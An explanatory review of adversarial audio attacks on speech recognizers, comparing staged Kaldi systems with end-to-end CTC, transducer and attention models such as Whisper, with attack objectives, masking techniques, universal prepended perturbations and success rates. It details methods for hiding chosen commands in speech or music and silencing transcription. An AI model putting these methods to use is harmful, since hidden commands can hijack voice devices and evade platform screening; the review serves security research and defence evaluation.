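# Robustness of end-to-end transformer speech recognition to adversarial audio

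## How one network came to do the whole job, and what an attack on it is

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. People use it to produce captions and meeting notes and to give commands to phones, cars and smart speakers, and online platforms use it to search uploaded audio for banned content. For decades, engineers built recognizers as a chain of separate parts. Since 2015, according to the overview *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020), the field has been moving to end-to-end recognizers, in which one neural network maps audio directly to text. A widely used example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and describes as robust.

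Adversarial audio is sound computed to make a speech recognizer fail. It is typically ordinary speech with a faint noise added, so a person still hears the original sentence but the recognizer outputs something else. The errors this noise can cause depend on how the recognizer converts audio to words.

### One sentence through a staged recognizer

A staged recognizer, one with separately built parts, cuts a recording into overlapping frames, usually 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. A two-second recording of somebody saying "turn off the alarm" gives about 200 frames. The recognizer reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe how much energy the sound has at different pitches.

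The acoustic model compares each frame with the phones, or speech sounds, of the language. It treats each phone as a hidden Markov model (HMM), a short chain of states, each of which can last for as many frames as the speaker dwells on it. In a hybrid system, the later form of staged recognizer, a neural network supplies the scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) notes that the other modules stay the same. The network outputs the probability of a state given the frame, but the search uses the probability of the frame given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's output by the overall probability of that state gives the value the search uses, up to a constant factor.

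The pronunciation dictionary connects phones to words. It lists "off" as a vowel followed by an F sound and "of" as a vowel followed by a V sound. The two are easy to confuse in fast speech, and here the language model helps: it holds the probabilities of word sequences, learned from text alone, and it gives "turn off the alarm" a far higher probability than "turn of the alarm". The decoder then searches for the best word sequence overall. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*, write the goal as

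$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

where $X$ is the sequence of frames, $Y$ a candidate transcript, $P(X \mid Y)$ the score from the acoustic side and $P(Y)$ the score from the language model. The probability of the audio itself, $P(X)$, is the same for every candidate and drops out.

In practice the decoder searches one large graph. Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for staged recognition, composes that graph from a language model, a dictionary that maps phones to words, a component that makes each phone depend on its neighbours, and the HMM definitions. The transcript can contain only words in the dictionary, because every path through the graph is a sequence of those words.

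*End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) describes the usual way to train such a system. Engineers first train an older statistical model to assign each frame to a state, then train the neural network on those assignments, then re-estimate the HMM, and repeat.

### One network instead

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) defines an end-to-end recognizer as an integrated model whose parts can be trained together and used together for recognition, without separately obtained sources of knowledge. The model is trained on recordings paired with transcripts. It outputs characters or short word pieces, so it needs no pronunciation dictionary. The same set of weights encodes spelling, pronunciation and word order.

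Developers moved to end-to-end systems because they were more accurate and simpler to engineer. Prabhavalkar and colleagues compare results on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that most of the attack papers also use. They report that the best published hybrid systems got about 2.3% of words wrong on the cleaner test set, while the best end-to-end system got 1.8% wrong. On the Switchboard telephone conversations, with 300 hours of training data, the figures were 6.6% and 5.4%. Google put its first streaming end-to-end recognizer into a product in 2019, on the Pixel 4 phone.

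Combining the stages into one network makes a recognizer less modular. An engineer can replace the language model of a staged recognizer, or train it on any amount of text. An end-to-end recognizer learns an implicit language model from its training transcripts, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe the methods researchers need to estimate that model before they can subtract it from the score. Their survey leaves open whether keeping the language model separate was a weakness or, because text is much easier to find than transcribed speech, an advantage.

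### What each piece of text depends on

All end-to-end recognizers have an encoder, which turns the frames $X$ into a shorter sequence of vectors $H = (h_1, \dots, h_T)$. They differ in how they produce a transcript $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ from $H$, specifically in what each output symbol depends on.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) outputs exactly one symbol per encoder vector: a character, or a "blank" that stands for no new character. To read off the transcript, one merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks. With ∅ for the blank, the ten symbols o o ∅ f f ∅ f ∅ ∅ ∅ become "off". If the blank between the two runs of f turned into another f, the same rule would give "of". Many alignments $A = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ lead to one transcript, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

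$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The sum runs over all alignments that collapse to $Y$. Each factor depends only on $h_t$ and not on any other output, so given the audio, the symbol at one moment has no influence on the symbol at the next. A CTC model by itself therefore cannot use the word it has already output, "turn", to prefer "off" to "of". But a sound can still affect the output at other moments. If the encoder mixes information across the whole recording, a noise in the first second can alter every $h_t$.

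The transducer (RNN-T) adds a second network, the prediction network, which summarizes the text so far. At each encoder vector the model may write several symbols or none, and a blank then moves it on to the next vector:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A} \prod_{\tau=1}^{T+L} P(a_\tau \mid y_{i_\tau}, \dots, y_0,\, h_{\tau - i_\tau})$$

Here $\tau$ indexes the output steps, $T of which are blanks and $L$ of which are real symbols; $i_\tau$ is the number of real symbols before step $\tau$; $y_0$ is a start marker; and $\tau - i_\tau$ is the position the model has reached in the audio. Each output depends on the earlier text and one encoder vector, but not on which frames produced that text.

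An attention decoder has no explicit alignment, so there is nothing to sum over:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{L+1} P(y_i \mid y_{i-1}, \dots, y_0,\, H)$$

Every token (a word or piece of a word) depends on all the earlier tokens and on the whole of $H$. For each new token, the decoder computes a weight for every encoder vector and takes the weighted average, so in principle it can draw on any part of the recording in any order. There are $L+1$ factors instead of $L$ because the last is for an end token. The attention decoder predicts this token as it does any other and stops when it outputs it, whereas CTC and the transducer stop when they run out of encoder vectors.

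Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that this freedom can cause problems even under ordinary conditions. They cite a comparison in which attention models did very poorly on long or noisy recordings, mainly because their alignment was too flexible, while CTC models, which have to move left to right, did much better.

### Whisper

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired foreign speech with English translations. The supervision is "weak" because nobody checked the transcripts by hand, although the team filtered out many bad ones, including the output of other speech recognizers. The team used an existing design, the encoder-decoder transformer, to study the effect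 of the data rather than of a new architecture. The released models range from "tiny", with 39 million parameters, to "large", with 1.55 billion.

Whisper processes audio 30 seconds at a time. It computes one frame for every 10 milliseconds, or 3,000 frames of 80 numbers each (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, give 128 in *Speech and Language Processing*). Two convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring frames, halve the sequence to 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. Each of the encoder's transformer layers then gives every position information from all the others, earlier and later, so the vector for the word "alarm" also reflects the rest of the 30 seconds.

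The decoder is an attention decoder of the same width and depth. Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of decoder a conditional language model: it predicts the next token from the text so far, as a text-only language model does, but with the audio as an additional condition. The audio enters through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad Q = H_{\text{dec}}W^Q,\quad K = H_{\text{enc}}W^K,\quad V = H_{\text{enc}}W^V$$

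$H_{\text{dec}}$ holds the decoder's current vectors, and $H_{\text{enc}}$ holds the encoder's output. The three $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $d_k$ is the length of each row of $K$. $QK^\top$ scores each audio position for its relevance to the next token. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the rows of $V$.

A fully featured speech system does more than transcribe. It also has to detect whether anyone is speaking, identify the language, and put in punctuation. Engineers used to build a component for each of these jobs. Whisper handles them with special tokens, vocabulary items that nobody ever pronounces and that steer the decoder. A multilingual model's output for "turn off the alarm" would run as follows:

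1. a start token, which marks the beginning of the prediction;
2. a language token, here the one for English, out of 99;
3. a task token, for either transcription or translation into English;
4. optionally, a token that switches timestamps off;
5. the text itself, with start and end times in between if timestamps are on;
6. an end token.

If the segment contains no speech, a no-speech token follows the start token. The user can set the language or let the model predict it. The English-only models begin with the start token alone, as Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Muting Whisper*. During training, Radford and colleagues sometimes put the preceding transcript text before the start token so that the model would learn to use context from before the current window. For recordings longer than 30 seconds, the window moves forward according to the timestamps the model predicts.

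The special tokens share one vocabulary with the words, so at every step the decoder spreads its probability over all of them together. The audio determines the language and when the decoder stops, as well as the words. Raina and colleagues note that the entire encoder-decoder is differentiable, which makes most attacks on Whisper possible. Anyone with the weights can compute how a tiny change in any audio sample would alter the probability of any token, including the end token.

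### Counting errors and measuring noise

The usual measure of a recognizer's mistakes is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted when the correct transcript is turned into the recognizer's output with the fewest edits, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the output for "turn off the alarm" is "return of the alarm clock and the radio too". Two words are substitutions ("return" for "turn", "of" for "off") and five are insertions ("clock and the radio too"), so the rate is $(2+5)/4$, or 175%. An empty output would have four deletions and score 100%. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed $N$, so a rate above 100% means that the recognizer has added words.

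WER has two weaknesses as a measure of harm. It treats all word errors equally, however much they change the meaning, so transcribing "turn off the alarm" as "turn on the alarm" gives an error rate of only 25%. It also depends on formatting. Radford and colleagues standardize the text before counting errors, and on several datasets this lowered the measured rate by up to 50%, usually because of quirks in the reference transcripts.

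For the size of a perturbation most papers give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{A_{\text{speech}}}{A_{\text{noise}}}$$

$P$ is power and $A$ is amplitude. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the second form has a factor of 20 instead of 10. At 40 dB, the second form gives $\log_{10}(A_{\text{speech}}/A_{\text{noise}}) = 2$, so the perturbation has 1/100 of the speech's amplitude, and the first form gives a power ratio of $10^4$, so it has 1/10,000 of the power. At 20 dB the perturbation would have a tenth of the speech's amplitude, and at 0 dB the two are equally strong.

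The ratio is usually averaged over the whole recording, which can make a short burst seem quieter than it is. If all the energy of a 40 dB perturbation on a ten-second recording fell within a single tenth of a second, its power during that moment would be 100 times its average, and the local ratio would be about 20 dB. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, warn that SNR reflects the change to the signal and not what people perceive, which has to be tested by asking listeners.

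### Kinds of attack

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the original waveform $x$, so the recognizer receives $x + \delta$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way. A targeted attack has to produce a transcript that the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder than causing an arbitrary error. Experimenters therefore score the two differently. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) reports the WER for untargeted attacks but counts a targeted attack as a success only if the transcript matches the target exactly.

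Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit audio and see the output, which may be a bare transcript or may include confidence scores. Chen and colleagues add a gray-box attacker, who knows some modules but not others. This category best fits staged recognizers, which are built from separate modules. Anyone can attempt a white-box attack on Whisper because OpenAI published its weights.

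Most perturbations are specific to one recording and take time to compute, so they cannot be used on live speech. A universal perturbation avoids this because the attacker computes it once, on a set of training recordings, and then adds the same sound to new recordings. Raina and colleagues put theirs before the speech rather than over it, as a fraction of a second of noise.

An attack transfers if it was computed on one model and also works on another. A black-box attacker can use transfer by computing the sound on a public model and then playing it to a private one. A digital attack feeds the altered file straight into the recognizer, while a physical attack plays it through a loudspeaker, so room echo, distance and the microphone all change the sound on the way.

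### The two standard objectives

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method for untargeted attacks. It looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $f$ is the recognizer, $y$ the correct transcript, $\epsilon$ the size limit, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct transcript a low probability. For an attention decoder the loss is normally the one from training, $-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid y_{i-1}, \dots, y_0, H)$. Training changes the weights to lower this number. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the audio to raise it.

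The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation, commonly with $p = 2$ or $p = \infty$. With $p = 2$ it is the square root of the summed squares of all samples, which corresponds to total energy and so to SNR. With $p = \infty$ it is the largest absolute sample value. The algorithm repeatedly takes a step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If $\delta$ then exceeds the limit $\epsilon$, the algorithm scales the whole perturbation down to the limit for $p = 2$, or clips every sample to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ for $p = \infty$. A universal attack uses a single $\delta$ for a set of recordings and replaces the loss on one recording with the average loss over the set.

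For targeted attacks most researchers start from the method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018. In the form that Zhan and colleagues give, it solves

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

Here $t$ is the target sentence, $\ell$ is the loss on that sentence (small when the model is close to outputting it), $\text{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording, and $\tau$ is a ceiling on that loudness. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two aims, a quiet perturbation and the right words. Olivier and Raj use a variant:

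$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_t\big) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

with $y_t$ as the target. The constant has moved to the other term. A larger $c$ in the original pushes harder toward the target sentence, and a larger $c$ in the variant pushes harder toward silence, so values of $c$ from different papers are not comparable. The variant starts with a generous $\epsilon$ and tightens it each time the model outputs the target, until the attack no longer succeeds or the allotted steps run out.

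Both methods can overstate how well a defence works because they rely on the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every audio sample to a coarse grid before recognition. A tiny change to a sample then usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails, yet the damaging inputs may all still exist. This is gradient masking, where misleading gradients make a model look robust. Random noise inside the defence can have a similar effect, since each computation then gives a different gradient. One warning sign is a black-box or transferred attack that does better than a white-box one, because a white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do better.

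The remedy is to test the defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. The attacker can get around rounding by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, and around randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs to recover a usable direction. Attacks designed for the undefended model are a weak test, so error rates reported from those attacks alone are best read as a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

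### Robust to what?

"Robust" has at least three meanings in speech recognition, which Olivier and Raj distinguish. A recognizer can be robust to new data, meaning that it stays accurate on speakers, microphones and topics unlike those in its training set. Researchers measure this by comparing its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Radford and colleagues use the term "effective robustness" for doing better on unfamiliar datasets than the error rate on the familiar one would predict. A recognizer can also be robust to random noise, such as hiss or pub chatter, which researchers test by measuring the WER as they add more noise. Finally, it can be robust to an adversary, who picks the most damaging noise within a size limit.

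Adversarial noise can be far quieter than random noise and have the same effect, as a rough calculation shows. Ten seconds of audio at Whisper's rate of 16,000 samples per second is 160,000 numbers, so a perturbation is a vector in 160,000 dimensions. If we treat the loss as linear near the original recording, only the part of the perturbation along the gradient affects it. For white noise, that part is typically about $1/\sqrt{160{,}000}$, or 1/400, of the vector's length. An attacker who follows the gradient can therefore get the same effect with 1/400 of the amplitude, which is 52 dB quieter. Real networks are not linear, so this figure doesn't predict the gap for any actual model, but the calculation explains how a recognizer could cope with a noisy pub and still fail on a sound that nobody notices. Radford and colleagues' evidence for Whisper's robustness covers new data and random noise;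 Olivier and Raj tested Whisper against adversarial attacks.

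## Attacks on staged recognizers and on the first end-to-end ones

In 2018 three research teams published ways to hide a chosen sentence in an ordinary recording. Two attacked Kaldi, the staged toolkit, and the third attacked DeepSpeech, an early end-to-end recognizer that uses CTC. An attack on a recognizer with an attention decoder, the kind Whisper has, followed in 2019.

All of these attacks succeeded nearly every time, even against the old pipeline, where a false sentence had to get through an acoustic model, a dictionary, a language model and a search, each built separately. The attacks differed more in how much work the attacker had to do first than in how often they succeeded.

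### Kaldi

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked a Kaldi system with a dictionary of over 100,000 words, trained on more than 80 hours of read newspaper sentences. They had the model's weights and fed the altered files directly to the recognizer.

The team left Kaldi's graph search out of the gradient calculation and targeted the neural network's output, the HMM state probabilities for each frame. They therefore had to choose which state should have the highest probability in every frame. The target sentence alone does not determine this, because people can say "open the door" quickly or slowly, and each speed gives a different sequence of states for the same words.

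The simplest solution is to divide the recording equally among the states of the target sentence. The team got better results from forced alignment, a Kaldi routine that takes a recording and a text and finds the most probable assignment of frames to states. For a text that nobody spoke, this picks out the timing at which the recording already comes closest to the target. If $s_t$ is the chosen state for frame $t$, the attacker can then minimize

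$$L = -\sum_t \log P(s_t \mid x)$$

To get from this loss back to the waveform, the team rebuilt Kaldi's feature extraction as extra layers of the network. With $\chi$ for the features and $F$ for the original network, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial F(\chi)} \cdot \frac{\partial F(\chi)}{\partial \chi} \cdot \frac{\partial \chi}{\partial x}$$

The last factor can be computed in easy steps. Cutting out a frame multiplies the samples by fixed weights, and the Fourier transform sums them with fixed coefficients. The squared magnitude $a^2 + b^2$ of each frequency has derivatives $2a$ and $2b$, and the logarithm of $x$ has derivative $1/x$.

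Schönherr and colleagues hid the noise with masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses masking to discard sounds that listeners would not hear. The team used the MP3 model to compute a hearing threshold for every moment and frequency of the original recording, then scaled the gradient at each step so that the perturbation grew mostly where it was still below the threshold. A parameter, $\lambda$, let it exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels.

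They measured WER against the hidden sentence, so a lower rate is better for the attacker. On 70 recordings, 500 steps with neither masking nor forced alignment gave a WER of 1.43%, but the noise was plainly audible, at 11.62 dB on the team's own scale of perceptible noise. Masking with $\lambda$ at 20 dB cut the noise to 7.04 dB but raised the WER to 64.29%. Adding forced alignment, which improved the choice of states, brought the WER down to 36.43% and the noise to 5.49 dB. Loosening the masking to $\lambda$ = 40 dB lowered the WER further, to 11.07% after 500 steps and 5.00% after 1,000.

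The paper's best success rate, 98% of 100 attempts on speech, comes from a separate test with randomly chosen pairs of recordings and target sentences. The team avoided pairs that needed more than six phones per second, because accuracy fell at high rates. It set $\lambda$ to 40 dB, allowed up to 5,000 steps and counted only exact matches as successes. Running 500 steps on a ten-second file took under two minutes on an ordinary desktop processor.

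In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners transcribed original and altered recordings with almost the same error rate (12.59% and 12.61%), and none of them made out the hidden text. But the noise was sometimes audible, and a second group of listeners usually rated the original higher when comparing the two side by side.

In one of the paper's recordings, Kaldi transcribed a news sentence about a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you". In a system built for newspaper text, the language model should give such a sentence a low probability. But the decoder multiplies that probability by the acoustic score, which the attacker controls.

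*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the other attack on Kaldi, hid spoken commands in songs. To learn which network outputs lead to which words, the team worked through Kaldi's source code, some 300,000 lines of shell script and 240,000 of C++. They then ran synthesized speech of each command through Kaldi, noted the most likely output in each frame, and altered the song until Kaldi's outputs for it matched. Kaldi decoded every word of all twelve commands correctly, at SNRs between 14 and 18.6 dB. None of the 204 people who listened online recognized a command, but between 15% and 28%, depending on the genre, noticed something abnormal.

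### DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text*, attacked DeepSpeech with its training loss, the CTC loss $-\log P(t \mid x+\delta)$ for a target sentence $t$. They differentiated this loss through the network and the feature extraction back to the waveform, and minimized it together with the size of the perturbation $\delta$. They did not have to choose any states, because the loss is computed directly from the audio and the target text. CTC adds up the probabilities of all alignments, so gradient descent can move toward whichever timing of the sentence is easiest.

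They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's speech collection, and gave each one ten wrong sentences as targets. DeepSpeech output the target exactly in every case. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the recording's, or about 1/35 as high, with a 95% interval from 15 to 45 dB below. A single example took about an hour to compute on a graphics processor, or a few minutes each if the attacker computed ten at once.

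Carlini and Wagner also used alignment to make the noise quieter. The CTC loss keeps pushing on characters that the model already transcribes as the attacker wants, which adds unnecessary noise. In a second version, they fixed the alignment found by their first attack and used a loss that drops to zero for a frame once the target character is the most likely. This reduced the average noise level from −31 to −38 dB, less than half the amplitude. But the quieter examples worked reliably only against greedy decoding, which takes the single most likely alignment. Beam search, which weighs several alignments together, often gave a text close to the target but not identical.

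The attack could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with a perturbation at −20 dB, and output 50 characters per second, its maximum, at −18 dB. Making the model transcribe nothing was easiest, and a perturbation below −45 dB was enough.

These attacks required many small steps. A single large step along the gradient reduced the loss at first, but the loss levelled off well before the model output the target. Treating the recognizer as linear near the original recording is therefore not accurate enough for targeted attacks on DeepSpeech.

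### An attention model

An attack on a recognizer with an attention decoder needs no alignment at all, and the attacker can use the ordinary training loss with the target sentence in place of the correct one. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used this method on a recognizer from Google's Lingvo toolkit that has recurrent layers in both its encoder and decoder.

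Like Schönherr and colleagues they used masking, but they made it part of the objective:

$$\ell(x, \delta, y) = \ell_{\text{net}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\big\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\big\}$$

Here $y$ is the target sentence, $K$ is the number of frequencies, $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency $k$, and $\theta_x(k)$ is the level below which the original recording masks it. The second term is zero when the perturbation stays below $\theta_x(k)$ at every frequency.

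Minimizing both terms from the start was difficult because a perturbation large enough to fool the network was hard to push back under the threshold. So the team first ignored masking and looked for a perturbation that had small peaks and produced the target sentence. It then lifted the limit on the peaks and turned on the masking term, raising $\alpha$ when the attack succeeded and lowering it when the attack failed.

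The attack succeeded on all 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, using target sentences about as long as the originals. The recognizer was less reliable on the unaltered recordings, where it got only 58.6% of sentences completely right.

The team asked listeners to judge distortion. They reported noise in 19% of the clean recordings, 23% of the masked examples and 66% of the examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between the clean recordings and the masked examples was not statistically significant. When asked to pick the more natural of two versions, listeners chose the clean recording over the masked example 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

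| Attack | Recognizer | Success | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi, staged | Up to 98%, exact sentence | SNR about 18 dB with $\lambda$ at 40 dB |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi, staged | 100%, counted by words | SNR 14 to 18.6 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech, CTC | 100%, exact sentence | Peak ratio −31 dB on average |
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo, attention | 100%, exact sentence | Noise reported in 23% of examples (clean: 19%) |

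### What stood in the attacker's way

Chen and colleagues divide the path from sound to text into modules and describe what an attacker can exploit in each. The same division helps to show which obstacles disappeared with the staged design:

| Stage | In a staged recognizer | In an end-to-end recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Air and microphone | Echo, distance and device noise, if the attacker plays the sound aloud | The same |
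| Preprocessing | Noise filters, speech detection and fixed feature extraction | Fixed feature extraction; Whisper handles speech detection with a token |
| Acoustic model | The attacker has to choose a state for each frame | An encoder, with no states to choose |
| Pronunciation dictionary | Only listed words can appear | None; any string of characters or word pieces can appear |
| Language model | A separate score that counts against unlikely sentences | With CTC, none unless developers add one; with attention, part of the network and its gradient |
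| Search | A graph search outside the gradient | Greedy or beam search, over probabilities that the attacker has optimized directly |

Attackers could target each stage of the old design. Microphones respond to ultrasound and even to laser light. Feature extraction discards information, so an attacker can find a sound that is gibberish to people but has nearly the same features as a command. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Faults in our ASRs* that the feature extraction steps are written by hand rather than learned, so attacks on them depend less on which model follows. Whisper still computes its input frames with a fixed formula, so training everything else together does not remove this weakness.

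Some obstacles to attack were specific to the early end-to-end models. Abdullah and colleagues note that recurrent networks, which pass a state from one time step to the next, complicate the attack because the gradient has to run back through every step. A transformer encoder compares all positions at once, so the gradient does not have to pass through a chain of time steps. Whisper's special tokens also give the attacker new targets.

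### Easier to compute, or easier to fool?

The claim that the unified design is less safe could mean that attacks on it are easier to compute, or that smaller perturbations are enough to fool it. Researchers can measure the two separately. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for example, measures both how many steps an attack needs to first succeed and how often it succeeds.

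On the first claim, the experiments show a clear difference in engineering effort. Schönherr and colleagues rebuilt part of Kaldi and had to find an alignment, and Yuan and colleagues studied its source code to work out what to target. Carlini and Wagner could use DeepSpeech's own training loss. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) notes that end-to-end models are convenient to train because they are differentiable, and that attackers can exploit the same property. Schönherr and colleagues' attack ran faster, taking minutes on a processor, while Carlini and Wagner's took about an hour on a graphics card. But the two attacks had different aims and took different numbers of steps, so their running times are weak evidence about the designs themselves.

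Staged systems do not inherently require the extra engineering, either. *Imperio* (2019), another attack on a hybrid system, needs only a gradient from the recognition network's output back to its input, so its authors expect it to carry over to end-to-end systems. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) uses a newer toolkit, K2, to build a hybrid recognizer that is differentiable from end to end, and attacks it with ordinary PGD. The attack ran for 500 steps, changed no sample by more than 0.01, and raised the error rate on 100 LibriSpeech recordings from 4.5% to 97.8%. An attack is therefore easy to compute when the recognizer is differentiable, even if its stages are not merged.

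None of the attack papers above ran a matched test of whether unifying the stages makes a recognizer easier to fool, and no such test seems to have been published. It would require training a staged and an end-to-end recognizer on the same data to about the same accuracy, then attacking both on the same recordings with the same target sentences, limit on perturbation size and number of steps.

The papers' separate figures can't replace a direct comparison, partly because they measure different things. Suppose the loudest sample of a recording has five times the recording's average (root-mean-square) amplitude, while the perturbation stays close to its own peak throughout. According to Qin and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's method tends to produce roughly this kind of perturbation. A peak ratio of −31 dB then corresponds to an SNR of 31 − 14 = 17 dB, about the same as in the attacks on Kaldi.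 Success rates of 100% don't settle the comparison either, because they don't show how much quieter the perturbations could have been. Qin and colleagues decline to compare their results directly with those of Schönherr and colleagues because the systems are too different.

Joshi and colleagues' results show how easily such a comparison could mislead. They limited the noise to 0.01 on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1, which is −31 dB relative to a recording that peaks at 0.35. At that limit, the hybrid system's output had an error rate of 41% against the target sentence, whereas DeepSpeech gave the exact target every time in Carlini and Wagner's attack, at the same average level. Any of several differences besides the staged design could explain this gap. Carlini and Wagner let each recording have as much noise as it needed and ran up to 5,000 steps, against 500 for Joshi and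 colleagues, and the two studies used different recordings and networks. Even running the same algorithm on both designs would not guarantee an equally strong test of each, because Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, found that the ranking of attack methods changes considerably from one architecture to another.

*Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) comes closest to a shared test, reporting error rates for the same kinds of masked recordings on both types of system. With the quietest mask, the WER rose from 13% to 35% on DeepSpeech and from 16% to 26% on wav2letter, another end-to-end recognizer. Among the staged systems, it rose from 32% to 48% on Kaldi and from 35% to 68% on CMU Sphinx. The increases for the two designs overlap, and the staged systems were much less accurate to begin with. The figures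 also don't measure how well attacks optimized against each system would work.

A small experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that an attacker may be able to fool both designs with a single file. The songs they had altered for Kaldi did not work on DeepSpeech. They then applied Carlini and Wagner's method to ten of these songs until DeepSpeech output the commands as well. Kaldi still recognized the commands in the new versions.

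## The same attack on three kinds of decoder

No matched test of staged and end-to-end recognizers seems to exist, but *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares an attention decoder, a transducer and a CTC output layer on encoders of the same design. The Google team looked for one sound that would make each model output a fixed text, whatever the speaker said. The attack worked on the attention model almost every time and on the CTC model almost never. Experiments that fit the noise to each recording seem to rank the designs differently, and part of the disagreement comes from the attacks themselves.

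### One encoder design, one sound

The encoder was a small Conformer, a transformer with convolutional layers in every block. The attention model and the transducer each had a recurrent network on top of the encoder, while the CTC model had only a single layer that turned each encoder vector into symbol probabilities. All three models had about ten million parameters and were trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Each was trained separately with its own loss, so the encoders had the same design but different weights.

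To find the sound, the team solved

$$\min_\delta \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \ell\big(\mathcal{T}(\delta, x),\, y'\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of 281,241 training recordings, $y'$ the target text, $\ell$ the model's own training loss, and $\mathcal{T}$ the way of applying the sound. There were two ways. For a recording of $n$ samples and a sound of $m$ samples, they give

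$$\text{added: } [x_1+\delta_1, \dots, x_m+\delta_m,\, x_{m+1}, \dots, x_n] \qquad \text{prepended: } [\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m,\, x_1, \dots, x_n]$$

The sound always lasted four seconds. Playing it over the start of the speech can drown out words, whereas prepending it leaves every word intact, so a prepended sound can disrupt the transcription only through what the model carries over from those opening seconds.

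Lu and colleagues were not trying to hide the sound, and they set $\epsilon$ to the full range of 16-bit audio. They counted a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly. They gave loudness as the sound's peak relative to the speech's, so +6 dB means a peak twice as high. On the 2,620 recordings of LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, they found:

| Decoder | Added, empty target | Added, "thank you" | Prepended, empty target | Prepended, "thank you" |
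|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.4% at −7.7 dB | 98.7% at −0.6 dB | 99.5% at −30.9 dB | 99.9% at −23.5 dB |
| Transducer | 14.7% at +6.0 dB | 1.9% at +6.0 dB | 41.2% at −3.5 dB | 35.7% at −0.2 dB |
| CTC | 3.3% at +6.0 dB | 0% at +6.0 dB | 1.3% at −4.7 dB | 0% at −0.3 dB |

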